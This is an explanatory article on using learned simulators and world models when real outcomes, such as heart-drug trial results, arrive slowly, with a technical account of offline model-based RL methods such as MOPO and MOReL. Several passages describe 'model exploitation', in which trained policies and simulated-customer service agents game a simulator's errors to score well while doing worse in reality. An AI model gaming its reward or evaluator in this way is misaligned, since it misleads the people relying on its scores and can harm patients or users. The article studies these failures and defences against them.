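# Learned world models and simulators as substitutes for slow real-world outcomes

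## Slow outcomes and the simulators that stand in for them

Some decisions have consequences that take months or years to appear, and researchers in several fields now use simulators to estimate them early. A simulator is any program that predicts what would follow from a chosen sequence of actions. Some simulators consist of equations for known mechanisms, such as the rate at which the body clears a drug. Others, which AI researchers usually call world models, are statistical models fitted to records of past cases. Robot engineers, online shops and designers of drug trials all rely on one sort or the other, and none of them can check a prediction until the real outcome arrives, which is the wait they used the simulator to avoid.

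### A five-year wait

The drug inclisiran lowers LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, by roughly 50 to 60 percent, which a blood test can show. Finding out whether it also prevents heart attacks took much longer. The University of Oxford and the manufacturer, Novartis, ran a trial called ORION-4, which enrolled 16,124 people with diseased arteries and planned to follow them for a median of about five years. Its entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *A double-blind randomized placebo-controlled trial assessing the effects of inclisiran* (2018), dates from October 2018. American regulators approved the drug for lowering cholesterol in December 2021. Novartis announced on 23 November 2026 that the drug had reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events, according to HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026), but the company will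 not publish the size of the effect until 2027.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, has terms for problems like this. The state is everything about the patient that affects what happens next, including the condition of the arteries, which the nurse can't see. The nurse has only observations: a blood sample, a list of medicines, and a report of any hospital stay. The action is whether to give an injection at the visit. The reward is a number that scores the result, say minus one for each heart attack or stroke and zero otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the observations so far. ORION-4 tested a very simple policy, described in ISRCTN: inject on the first day, again at three months, and then every six months, regardless of the blood test results. The horizon is the number of steps, which is about eleven injections over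 five years on that schedule. A rollout is one simulated run of a policy. The program starts from a patient's state, applies the injection, predicts the state at the next visit, and repeats the process from that predicted state until it reaches the horizon.

A chess program can lose a million games while it learns, but finding the best inclisiran schedule by trial and error would take five years per result, and the failures would be patients' heart attacks. Testing ten schedules one after another would take 50 years. Testing them side by side, with groups as large as ORION-4's, would require about 80,000 patients.

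Delay also makes feedback less useful when it arrives. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) explains that a learning algorithm keeps updating its policy while it waits for an action's reward, so the reward reflects a policy no longer in use. The standard correction multiplies each old record by a ratio, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. After twenty updates, the ratio is 6.7 if each update makes the action 10 percent more likely, and 0.12 if each makes it 10 percent less likely. Because the ratio changes exponentially with the number of updates, a few records come to dominate the calculation, and the usual safeguard, which clips ratios far from one, can leave almost nothing to learn from.

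Two weeks before the ORION-4 announcement, results from another trial gave reason to doubt that a blood test can stand in for the outcome itself. Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, recounts that genetic studies had long pointed to lipoprotein(a), a different fatty particle in the blood, as a cause of heart disease. The drug pelacarsen cut it by an average of 78 percent in a seven-year trial with more than 8,300 patients, but the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports no change in the time to a major cardiovascular event. One failure does not discredit every marker, and lower LDL cholesterol did go with fewer events in ORION-4, but the blood tests looked good for both drugs. Relying on a marker is like using a simulator with a single assumption, that lowering the marker lowers the risk, and a fuller simulator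 has more assumptions that can be wrong.

### Mechanisms, records and mixtures

A mechanistic simulator starts from scientific equations and uses data only to set a few numbers in them. A learned simulator starts from a flexible model, usually a neural network, and learns nearly everything from logged data, the records of past situations, actions and results. In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) compare the two for the anaesthetic propofol, where a doctor needs the dose that will produce a target concentration in the brain. The textbook equations are stable but incomplete. The neural network captures what they omit but can fail badly on doses or patients unlike those in its training data. This is a serious defect because simulators are often used to test actions that nobody has tried.

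Their hybrid adds the two together:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = F_{\text{mech}} + F_{\text{net}} + (G_{\text{mech}} + G_{\text{net}})\,\eta(t)$$

$X$ is the state and $\eta(t)$ the intervention, such as an infusion rate. The $F$ terms describe how the system changes on its own, and the $G$ terms how it responds to the intervention. Each has a textbook part and a learned correction. In one test the real system was a thick swinging rod, but the textbook part assumed a pendulum with all its mass at a point, so the network had to learn the difference. The network in a hybrid can end up modeling the whole system and bypassing the textbook equations, because that often fits the data better. To prevent this, Meir and colleagues first estimated the physical parameters with an encoder trained on synthetic data from the equations, then froze that encoder and trained the corrections. The hybrid outperformed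 both the equations alone and the network alone, most clearly outside the range of the training data, though the pendulum and propofol injection it was tested on are very different from five years of heart disease.

*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (National Academies, 2024) argues that the amount of available data should determine how much a simulator relies on a learned model and how much on a mechanistic one. An airline engine has sensor records from a whole fleet, and most decisions about it fall within conditions the fleet has already met, so its simulator can rely mainly on a learned model. A cancer patient has only a few scans, and the doctor needs predictions that go well beyond them, so the simulator has to rely more on the mechanistic model.

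The same committee wants "digital twin" to mean more than a good simulation. By its definition, a twin mimics one particular system, takes in new data as that system changes, and informs decisions that in turn act on the system. The National Academies treat this two-way exchange as central. In practice, people use the term more loosely, and many medical "twins" are simulators that researchers have set to one patient's measured state. "World model" is used even more loosely. World Labs complains in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) that the phrase covers both physics engines and video generators whose cities look flawless from the air but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through them.

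### Forecasting, scoring and training

A trial designer could run a simulator of heart patients to forecast the result of ORION-4 before enrolling anyone. A hospital could use it to compare a fixed policy, such as the six-monthly injections, with current practice. A programmer could use it to train a new policy that sets each patient's dose from the blood tests.

Training places far greater demands on the simulator than forecasting or scoring does. Write $\rho(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ would earn in the real world and $\hat\rho(\pi)$ for its average reward over simulated rollouts. Forecasting and scoring need these two numbers to agree only for one or two policies, which were chosen without using the simulator. Training searches for the policy with the largest $\hat\rho$, which may be large because the policy is good or because the simulator overestimates its reward.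 Suppose a thousand candidate schedules would each prevent exactly 10 heart attacks per thousand patients, and the simulator's estimates scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be between 16 and 17, and training returns that schedule.

Real training is worse than this lottery, because the algorithm moves step by step towards whatever raises the score instead of drawing candidates at random. This takes it into regions where the simulator has little data behind it. Small errors also grow during a rollout, since each wrong prediction becomes the next input. In robotics, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) warns that many models look strong against recorded sequences but degrade sharply once a policy acts on the model's own output. When a policy scores well by using the simulator's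 errors and does worse in reality, researchers call it model exploitation. Yang gives the example of customer-service agents that practise on simulated customers and learn the quirks of the simulation. A common defence is to lower the predicted value of actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

### What usually happens and what an action causes

A learned simulator can also be wrong even with plenty of data. Suppose doctors give a life-saving drug mostly to the sickest patients.

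| | On the drug | Deaths | Not on the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Severe illness | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both severity groups, yet treated patients as a whole die nearly twice as often as untreated ones. This happens because severity influences both the treatment and the outcome, which is called confounding. If the records include severity, an analyst can compare patients of equal severity and calculate that treating everyone would bring deaths to 22.5 percent, against 30 percent for treating no one. If the records leave severity out, the confounding is unmeasured, and even a model that fits them perfectly will wrongly predict that the drug increases deaths.

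The 33 percent in the bottom row is a correct forecast for the next patient whom these doctors choose to treat, which makes the problem hard to spot. It is wrong as an estimate of what would happen if someone gave the drug regardless of severity. Statisticians write the forecast as $p(Y \mid H, A)$, the outcome given the history and the action, and the effect of intervening as $P(Y \mid H, \mathrm{do}(A=a))$. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) argues that a model of the first does not automatically provide the second. A low prediction error does not guarantee it either. In a synthetic benchmark that *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes, the model with the lowest error did not represent where an action enters the scene.

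In the extreme case, a model's predictions don't depend on the action at all. If doctors gave the drug to every severe patient, a model could predict those patients' deaths just as well without the treatment column. *AnyGoal* (2026) shows how a simulator trained on one policy's logs can similarly end up predicting what usually happens under that policy, regardless of the action it is given. Some video models never receive the action as an input, so they average over whatever people did in the footage. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that this limits their use for planning.

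Learning from intensive-care records has already produced bad advice of this sort. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) reports learned policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no comparable patients who had gone untreated, and therefore no bad outcomes to count against minimal treatment, so the algorithm favored it. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) recounts a milder example, in which a mortality predictor can learn that asthma makes pneumonia safer because asthmatics with pneumonia more often get intensive care.

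Not every log has this defect. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* points out that the two quantities are equal when the log contains everything the controller knew when it acted, as it does with many tabletop robots. Random assignment also makes them equal in medicine, because the treatment then doesn't depend on how sick the patient is. But ORION-4 randomized patients between only two policies. Hospital records cover many more, although they also reflect the doctors' reasons for choosing each treatment.

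Even hospital records lack some kinds of cases. Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, considers patients on the newer weight-loss drugs. Those who have lost a lot of weight in six months without side effects almost never stop treatment then. A digital twin will still produce a weight curve for such a patient after stopping, and the curve looks the same as one based on hundreds of real cases. If comparable patients did stop, their outcomes can correct the twin. In simulated tests, Cao's correction reduced the disagreement among four twins from 0.66 to 0.03 percentage points of weight loss. If no comparable patients stopped, the prediction depends on the twin's mechanism and on however its learned part happens to extrapolate.

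### Practice in the model, correction from the world

Yang's February 2026 position paper proposes learned simulators as a general intermediary between AI agents and the world. Reinforcement learning has done best in games, mathematics and coding, where agents can try actions quickly, and Yang attributes its slower progress elsewhere to the time that acting takes. A robot has to move in real time, and a scientific prediction can take months to check. Training agents to imitate experts avoids the trials, but the resulting agents cope poorly with unfamiliar tasks. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from logged data alone, has to be pessimistic about whatever the data does not cover. Hand-written simulators differ from reality, and a policy trained in one carries the simulator's errors into the real world.

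Yang proposes that the agent practise mostly inside a learned simulator and act in the real world only sparingly, to gather data and test what it has learned. Each real trial updates both the simulator and the agent. The simulator should predict the next state, the reward, and the time and resources each action takes, so that the agent can try quick actions that need few resources before it commits to slow ones.

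The loop is more than thirty years old, and Yang credits it to Richard Sutton. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of programs that take a real step, use the result to improve both their policy and their learned model of the world, then train on steps the model generates before acting again. Sutton tried Dyna on a navigation task. In a follow-up, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, he acknowledged that such models are "ofttimes incorrect".

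Dyna can work with an incorrect model because it keeps correcting the model with real experience. A policy that exploits an error in the model tends to reach, in the real world, the situations where the model's predictions were too optimistic, and the disappointing results help correct the next version. This works well when a real step takes a second, and probably still works when it takes a day. With a trial like ORION-4, each round of correction takes five years or more. Yang's gold standard for a simulator is the real-world performance of an agent trained in it, and measuring that for a heart drug means waiting to see how many patients have heart attacks.

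Anyone who uses a simulator in place of a slow outcome has to keep the policy from exploiting the simulator's errors. They also have to validate the simulator before the slow outcome arrives, by checking its predictions against real outcomes it was not fitted to. Old records help only up to a point, since a proof shows that logged data alone cannot certify a simulator. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in which a learned model overestimated how well a new treatment policy would do. The researchers could detect the overestimate because their patients were also simulated, which let them compute the policy's true performance, whereas with real patients they would have had only the estimate.

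## Learning a policy from logs with a learned model: MOPO and MOReL

Dyna recovers from a wrong model because every real step brings new data. An algorithm that learns only from logged data gets no new data, so if its policy exploits an error in the model, further training won't correct it. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that learned simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside their training data. MOPO and MOReL, published by two groups in May 2020, train a policy in such a simulator. Both algorithms estimate where the model's predictions are unreliable and penalize the policy for going there. Both groups worked mainly with simulated robots, whose true performance takes little time to measure, so they could check whether the trained policies worked.

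### Why the winning action disappoints

The highest of many unbiased estimates is usually too high, as with the thousand heart-drug schedules. The overestimate grows as the search covers more candidates, but more and more slowly. If every action is truly worth 0 and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is typically about 1.5 with 10 actions, 2.5 with 100, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million.

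The choice of action does no harm in this example, because all the actions are equally good. Harm comes when the errors are uneven. Suppose 90 actions are common in the logs and have a true value of 1, and the model estimates them with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are rare in the logs and have a true value of 0, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The best of the common actions will look worth about 1.25. About two times in three, at least one of the rare actions will look better than that, and the algorithm will choose a worthless action over 90 good ones.

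If the algorithm subtracts two standard deviations from every estimate before choosing, the estimates for common actions fall by 0.2 and those for rare actions fall by 2, so it picks a rare action only about 1 percent of the time. Penalizing uncertain estimates in this way is called pessimism. It works here because the example supplies the standard deviations, but with a real model we have to estimate them.

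These examples involve a single choice. A policy makes one at every step of a rollout, so the length of the rollout matters too.

### Small errors over long horizons

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy's total discounted reward is at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Researchers call this number the effective horizon, and it is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

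The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the gap between a policy's value in the world, $V$, and its value in the model, $\hat V$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first symbol, $\epsilon_R$, is the largest error in a predicted reward. The second, $\epsilon_T$, is the largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where the model has put it. A model that moves 1 percent of the probability to a wrong state has an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.02, and the 2 in the denominator undoes the double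 counting. Other papers use the total variation distance, which is half as large, so equivalent formulas can differ by a factor of two.

The proof looks one step ahead. Let $D$ be the largest gap between the two values from any starting state. The first reward contributes at most $\epsilon_R$ to it. The model then sends at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to a wrong state, which can cost at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, discounted once. With the remaining probability, model and world arrive in the same state and face a gap of at most $D$ again, also discounted once. Therefore

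$$D \;\le\; \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma. The horizon appears squared in the last term because an error can happen at any of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and can spoil roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ later rewards. Errors in the predicted reward do less harm, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, since each one affects only its own step.

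Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright and nothing after it falls. The robot has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step, but the learned model predicts that it will never fall.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Value in the model | True value | Overestimate | Largest gap the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
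| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 909 | 9,990 |

The same 1 percent error inflates the value by 9 percent over the short horizon, doubles it over the middle one, and multiplies it by eleven over the long one. In the bottom row the lemma allows a gap of 9,990 when no policy can earn more than 1,000, so it gives no information. Lobel and Parr trace this to the recursion, which lets the model misplace more probability at every step even after all of it is misplaced, as if a robot that had fallen could fall again. Their own bound tracks the probability on which model and world still agree, which is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ after $t$ steps, and it reproduces the overestimates in the table exactly. They use the same example, with model and world exchanged, to prove that no better general bound exists. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms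 for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training simulators differently, because sharper analysis can add little.

These formulas depend on the number of steps, not on how long each step takes. The inclisiran schedule has about eleven steps in five years, so a model that missed a 1 percent risk at each step would miss a total risk of about 10 percent. A robot that adjusts its joints 50 times a second takes a thousand steps in 20 seconds. Slow problems are easier than fast ones in this one respect, but predicting a patient's next six months to within 1 percent is much harder than predicting a robot's next fiftieth of a second that accurately.

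The lemma compares how one policy performs in the model and in the world. Lobel and Parr show that if an algorithm finds the best policy for the model and uses it in the world, that policy can fall short of the world's best policy by up to twice the gap, because its return in the model may be too high and the best policy's return there too low. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. That average can be high even when the average error on the logs is very low, because a new policy can visit states and actions that the logs don't cover.

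### MOPO: paying for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, started from an existing algorithm called MBPO, or model-based policy optimization, which trains a policy on short simulated rollouts. MBPO was meant for agents that keep gathering real data. MOPO adapts it to a fixed set of logs:

1. Train seven neural networks separately on the logs and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a bell curve for the next state and reward, with a mean and a spread.
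2. Draw a state from the logs and start a rollout there. The current policy chooses the actions, and one of the five networks, picked at random at each step, supplies the next state. On the standard robot tasks a rollout lasts one step or five.
3. Replace each predicted reward $\hat r(s,a)$ with $\hat r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts and $\lambda$ sets the price of uncertainty.
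4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, on batches that contain 5 percent logged transitions and 95 percent simulated ones.
5. Go back to the second step with the new policy.

Starting from logged states keeps the rollouts near the data, and stopping after a few steps limits how far an error can grow. Training still accounts for long-term reward because the reinforcement learning algorithm also estimates the total reward that follows each state and action. But errors in the simulated transitions carry over into that estimate.

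An idealised version of this algorithm has a proven guarantee. Here $\rho(\pi)$ and $\hat\rho(\pi)$ now mean the policy's discounted total rewards in the world and in the model. The proof uses rollouts that follow the model for the first $j$ steps and the real world after that. Their discounted total reward is $\rho(\pi)$ when $j=0$ and approaches $\hat\rho(\pi)$ as $j$ grows. Raising $j$ by one replaces one real transition with a modelled one, so the gap between $\hat\rho(\pi)$ and $\rho(\pi)$ is a sum of single-transition errors along the path the policy takes in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, a modelled transition that misplaces a share $d$ of the probability can change the value by at most $\gamma d\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

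Now suppose that $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than the misplaced share, for any state and action. Set $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and write $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for the discounted total of $u$ along the policy's simulated rollouts. The penalised score is then a lower bound on the real one:

$$\rho(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat\rho(\pi) - \lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

MOPO picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the best penalised score. Its real reward is at least that score, which is at least the penalised score of any rival $\pi$. And since the model can underrate the rival by no more than $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$,

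$$\rho(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

The policy that produced the logs should stay where the model is accurate, so its $\epsilon_u$ should be small and MOPO should do about as well as the people or programs it learned from. MOPO can come close to the best possible policy only if that policy also stays where the model is accurate.

For the walking robot, the guaranteed lower bound is far below the true score. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards up to 1, $\lambda$ is 99. The model misplaces 1 percent of the probability, so the penalty is 0.99 per step, which cancels nearly the whole reward. The penalised score is 1, the unpenalised score is 100, and the true score is about 50. The bound holds, but an engineer who relied on it would not deploy a fairly good robot.

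In practice, Yu and colleagues don't use the theoretical $\lambda$ or have a $u$ that satisfies the assumption. They say that the networks' predicted spread "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they tune $\lambda$. For most of the standard tasks, they tried the four combinations of a rollout length of one or five and a $\lambda$ of one or five, ran the resulting policies in the true environment, and reported the best. This takes little computer time with a simulated robot. For a drug like inclisiran, it would require four five-year trials, because MOPO has no way to choose between the combinations using the logs.

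The penalty mattered most when the task required new behavior. In one test, the logs came from a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learning to run, but the new policy was also rewarded for jumping. The best logged episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017. Without the penalty, the average was −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across six training runs, so some runs must have scored far below zero. On logs for the original running task, the penalty barely changed the average (6,406 with it and 6,409 without) but made the runs more consistent.

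A second test measured how far this generalization goes. From logs of a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, MOPO learned to run at an angle of 30 degrees and scored 2,531, against 2,312 for the best logged episode. At 45 degrees it fell somewhat short of the best episode. At 60 degrees it scored 841 against the best episode's 1,954, and at 90 degrees its average was negative. The penalty kept the policy from exploiting the model, but it couldn't make up for the lack of sideways running in the logs.

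The MOPO paper also tests the method on choosing doses of two HIV drugs in a simulator of the infection. MOPO's average score was 13,485, about twice that of the logged episodes and above the 11,709 of BEAR, a method that learns without a model. An agent that could experiment freely on the simulated patients scored 25,716. The gap between that score and MOPO's is a rough measure of the performance lost in this case by learning only from logs.

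### MOReL: stopping at the edge of the data

MOPO lets a policy cross an uncertain region if the reward on the other side outweighs the penalty. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It classifies a state-action pair as known if the model is guaranteed to misplace no more than a share $\alpha$ of the probability over next states, and as unknown otherwise. If a rollout reaches an unknown pair, the simulator moves the policy to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward, $-\kappa$, at every step. The policy then trains in this altered simulator as if it were the real world.

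Nobody can check the guarantee directly, so the practical version of MOReL again relies on an ensemble. It trains four networks on the same logs, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. For each state and action, it takes the largest distance between any two of the four predictions, and if that distance exceeds a threshold, it treats that state and action as unknown. MOPO instead uses the spread that the networks themselves predict. Yu and colleagues also tried disagreement between the networks in MOPO, and it did as well as the predicted spread on the standard tasks and somewhat worse on the jumping cheetah and the angled ant.

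MOReL has its own guarantee. Suppose the starting states are known, rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $\kappa$ equals $R_{\max}$. Then a policy's score in the pessimistic simulator can exceed its real reward by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $R_{\max}$ at 1, this is 19,800 times $\alpha$, while total reward ranges from −100 to 100. Limiting the possible overestimate to 1 percent of that range would require a guaranteed one-step error of at most about 0.01 percent. Most learned simulators cannot meet that requirement, so here too the theorem is more useful for explaining the design than for certifying a particular policy.

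The pessimistic simulator can, however, underrate a policy that would do well after reaching unknown pairs. The size of this loss depends on how soon the policy reaches one. If $T$ is the step at which it first does so, the loss is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\gamma^T$, plus the error term above. In the same example, the loss could be up to 121 if the policy reaches an unknown pair at step 50, but only 1.3 at step 500. Adding more logs of the same kind shrinks the model's error, but it can't remove this loss if the best policy does things that nobody in the logs did. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case every algorithm restricted to logged data has nearly as large a loss, so the limitation comes from the data rather than their method.

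In the experiment most relevant to exploitation, MOReL trained one policy in the plain learned model and another in the pessimistic version, and measured both in the true environment throughout training. The policy trained in the plain model did well at first, with scores similar to those of earlier methods, but after a few hundred updates its real performance fell sharply on three of the four simulated robots. With the HALT state, real performance rose almost steadily. The score in the pessimistic simulator never substantially exceeded real performance, so someone watching only that score would not have been badly misled, at least on these tasks.

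The quality of the logs still limited how well the learned policy could perform. With logs from random behavior instead of equally large logs from a partly trained policy, MOReL's result fell from 3,642 to 2,354 for a one-legged hopping robot and from 3,663 to 1,001 for the ant.

### COMBO: lowering values without estimating uncertainty

Both algorithms need a reliable estimate of the model's uncertainty. *COMBO* (2021) removes this requirement on the grounds that such estimates are difficult and unreliable with deep networks. It still uses rollouts simulated by a learned model, but it penalizes Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of the total reward that follows from taking an action in a state, instead of the rewards themselves. Training lowers the Q-values of state-action pairs that appear in the simulated rollouts but lie outside the logs, so an action needs support in the data to be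 rated highly.

According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the user still has to choose how conservative COMBO should be and which simulated pairs to penalise. The COMBO paper proves that, under its assumptions, the new policy is a safe improvement on the logged one, but it lists choosing these settings from logged data alone as an unsolved problem. MOPO avoided that problem by testing in the true environment. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts MOReL's halting rule, MOPO's penalty and COMBO's policy update into one program and lets users combine them.

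### Scores on D4RL, then and now

Researchers compare these methods on *D4RL* (2020), a collection of logged datasets for simulated robots and other control problems. The 2020 comparisons used three robots: a hopper with one leg, a two-legged walker and the cheetah. Each has four kinds of logs. "Random" logs come from an untrained policy and "medium" logs from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" logs contain everything that happened while a policy trained up to medium level, and "medium-expert" logs combine medium behavior with that of a fully trained policy. After learning from the logs, a policy runs in the original environment, and its reward $R$ becomes a score:

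$$100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Random behavior scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. For the hopper, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding rewards as −20 and 3,234, so a policy with a reward of 1,607 scores 50.

The next table shows the 2020 scores averaged over the twelve datasets. The averages for imitation and MBPO are calculated from the individual results in the MOPO paper, and the others come from the MOReL paper.

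| Method | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOReL | Learned model, halts in unknown regions | 64.4 |
| CQL | No model, lowers the values of unfamiliar actions | 54.9 |
| MOPO | Learned model, penalises uncertainty | 36.6 |
| Imitation | Copies the logged actions | 25.1 |
| MBPO | Learned model, no penalty | 23.5 |
| Soft actor-critic | No model, no protection | 4.1 |

A learned model helped a great deal even without pessimism, since MBPO trains its policy with soft actor-critic and scored far higher than soft actor-critic alone. But MBPO did no better on average than imitating the logs, and the further gains of MOPO and MOReL came from pessimism. Results varied widely between datasets. On the hopper's medium logs, MOReL scored 95.4 and MOPO 28.0, while on the cheetah's medium-replay logs, MOReL scored 40.2 and MOPO 53.1. On the hopper's medium-expert logs, MOPO's penalty seems to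 have hurt, since MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and imitation 111.9.

That last result fits a wider complaint, made in *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the logs contain expert behavior. MOReL can have the same problem. In a comparison in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026), it scored 8.4 on cheetah logs that came entirely from an expert, while a method that stays close to the logged actions scored 105.7. An algorithm with this problem would not help a hospital whose doctors already treat patients well.

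Scores have risen a good deal since 2020. Lin and colleagues report an average of 91.0 over eighteen D4RL datasets, compared with 65.1 for MOReL. Their method keeps a pool of learned models and gives most weight to those that predict the lowest value for an action. The eighteen datasets include six additions, such as the expert logs, to the twelve kinds used in 2020. On those twelve, their method averages 81.7, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a best average of 80.8. Some of the rise may come from the data, because recent work such as *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses the second version of the datasets, which didn't exist in 2020. D4RL remains in common use, and *Minari* (2026), a public library of logged data, hosts 31 of its datasets.

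Researchers no longer agree that the penalty is responsible for these methods' success. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models* still calls it crucial, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) finds that strong penalties generally hurt performance and that a small penalty works about as well as none.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

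MOPO's uncertainty estimate can be too high when outcomes depend heavily on chance, because the spread its networks predict includes randomness that no model could remove. Lin and colleagues tested the older algorithms on selling a currency holding by a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. MOPO scored 64.7 and COMBO 55.0, against 100.4 for a simple method without a model. Even a perfect model of the exchange rate would predict a wide spread, and MOPO would penalize the policy for it. This penalty probably explains only part of the result, since COMBO uses no such estimate and did worse.

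An error estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the policy can then exploit the model's errors. Disagreement between networks captures only the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose five networks predict 15.0, 14.9, 15.1, 15.0 and 15.0 for an outcome whose true value is 10. Their disagreement is about 0.1, but their error is 5. This can easily happen, because the networks have the same design and learn from the same logs. If a response rises in a straight line over every dose in the records and levels off just beyond them, all five networks will probably continue the line. The networks differ because of their random starting weights, which contain no information about the missing doses.

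Researchers can count such cases when they know the right answers. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer. An algorithm that learns from logs can't compute this share for actions that nobody took, because the logs don't contain their outcomes.

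Some evidence does support ensembles. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with the model's true error during a rollout of the hopper, and the variance across the ensemble followed the error most closely. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, call disagreement a reliable measure of what a model has yet to learn. They use it to discard simulated rollouts and report better results in driving, games and robot control. But their agent keeps collecting real data, with a bonus for visiting places where the networks disagree. If the networks agree on something false, the agent may eventually collect data that contradicts them, which an algorithm limited to a fixed set of logs cannot do.

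*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five copies of a model, differing only in their random seed, ranks the model's errors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, disagreement scored 0.678 on behavior like that in the training data but only 0.027 on random actions, the kind of situation it is supposed to detect. Combining disagreement with a separate measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking overall, but the paper does not call the result a calibrated estimate of uncertainty.

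*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between ensemble disagreement and prediction error one step ahead on familiar data. When one prediction came from the worst quarter and one from the rest, disagreement was higher for the worse one 80 percent of the time. Disagreement ranked errors less accurately later in the rollout. Error and disagreement both grow with the number of steps, which alone can produce a high correlation when predictions from different steps are pooled. In every condition, the step count ranked the pooled errors as well as the ensemble did.

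A correlation of 0.56 would be respectable for many purposes, but MOPO's proof requires $u$ to be at least as large as the error for every state and action. Meeting that condition on average isn't enough because of the selection effect. Training searches for the highest value of predicted reward minus penalty, and that value can be high because the model is too optimistic and the penalty too small. Among many candidates, usually some will have both problems.

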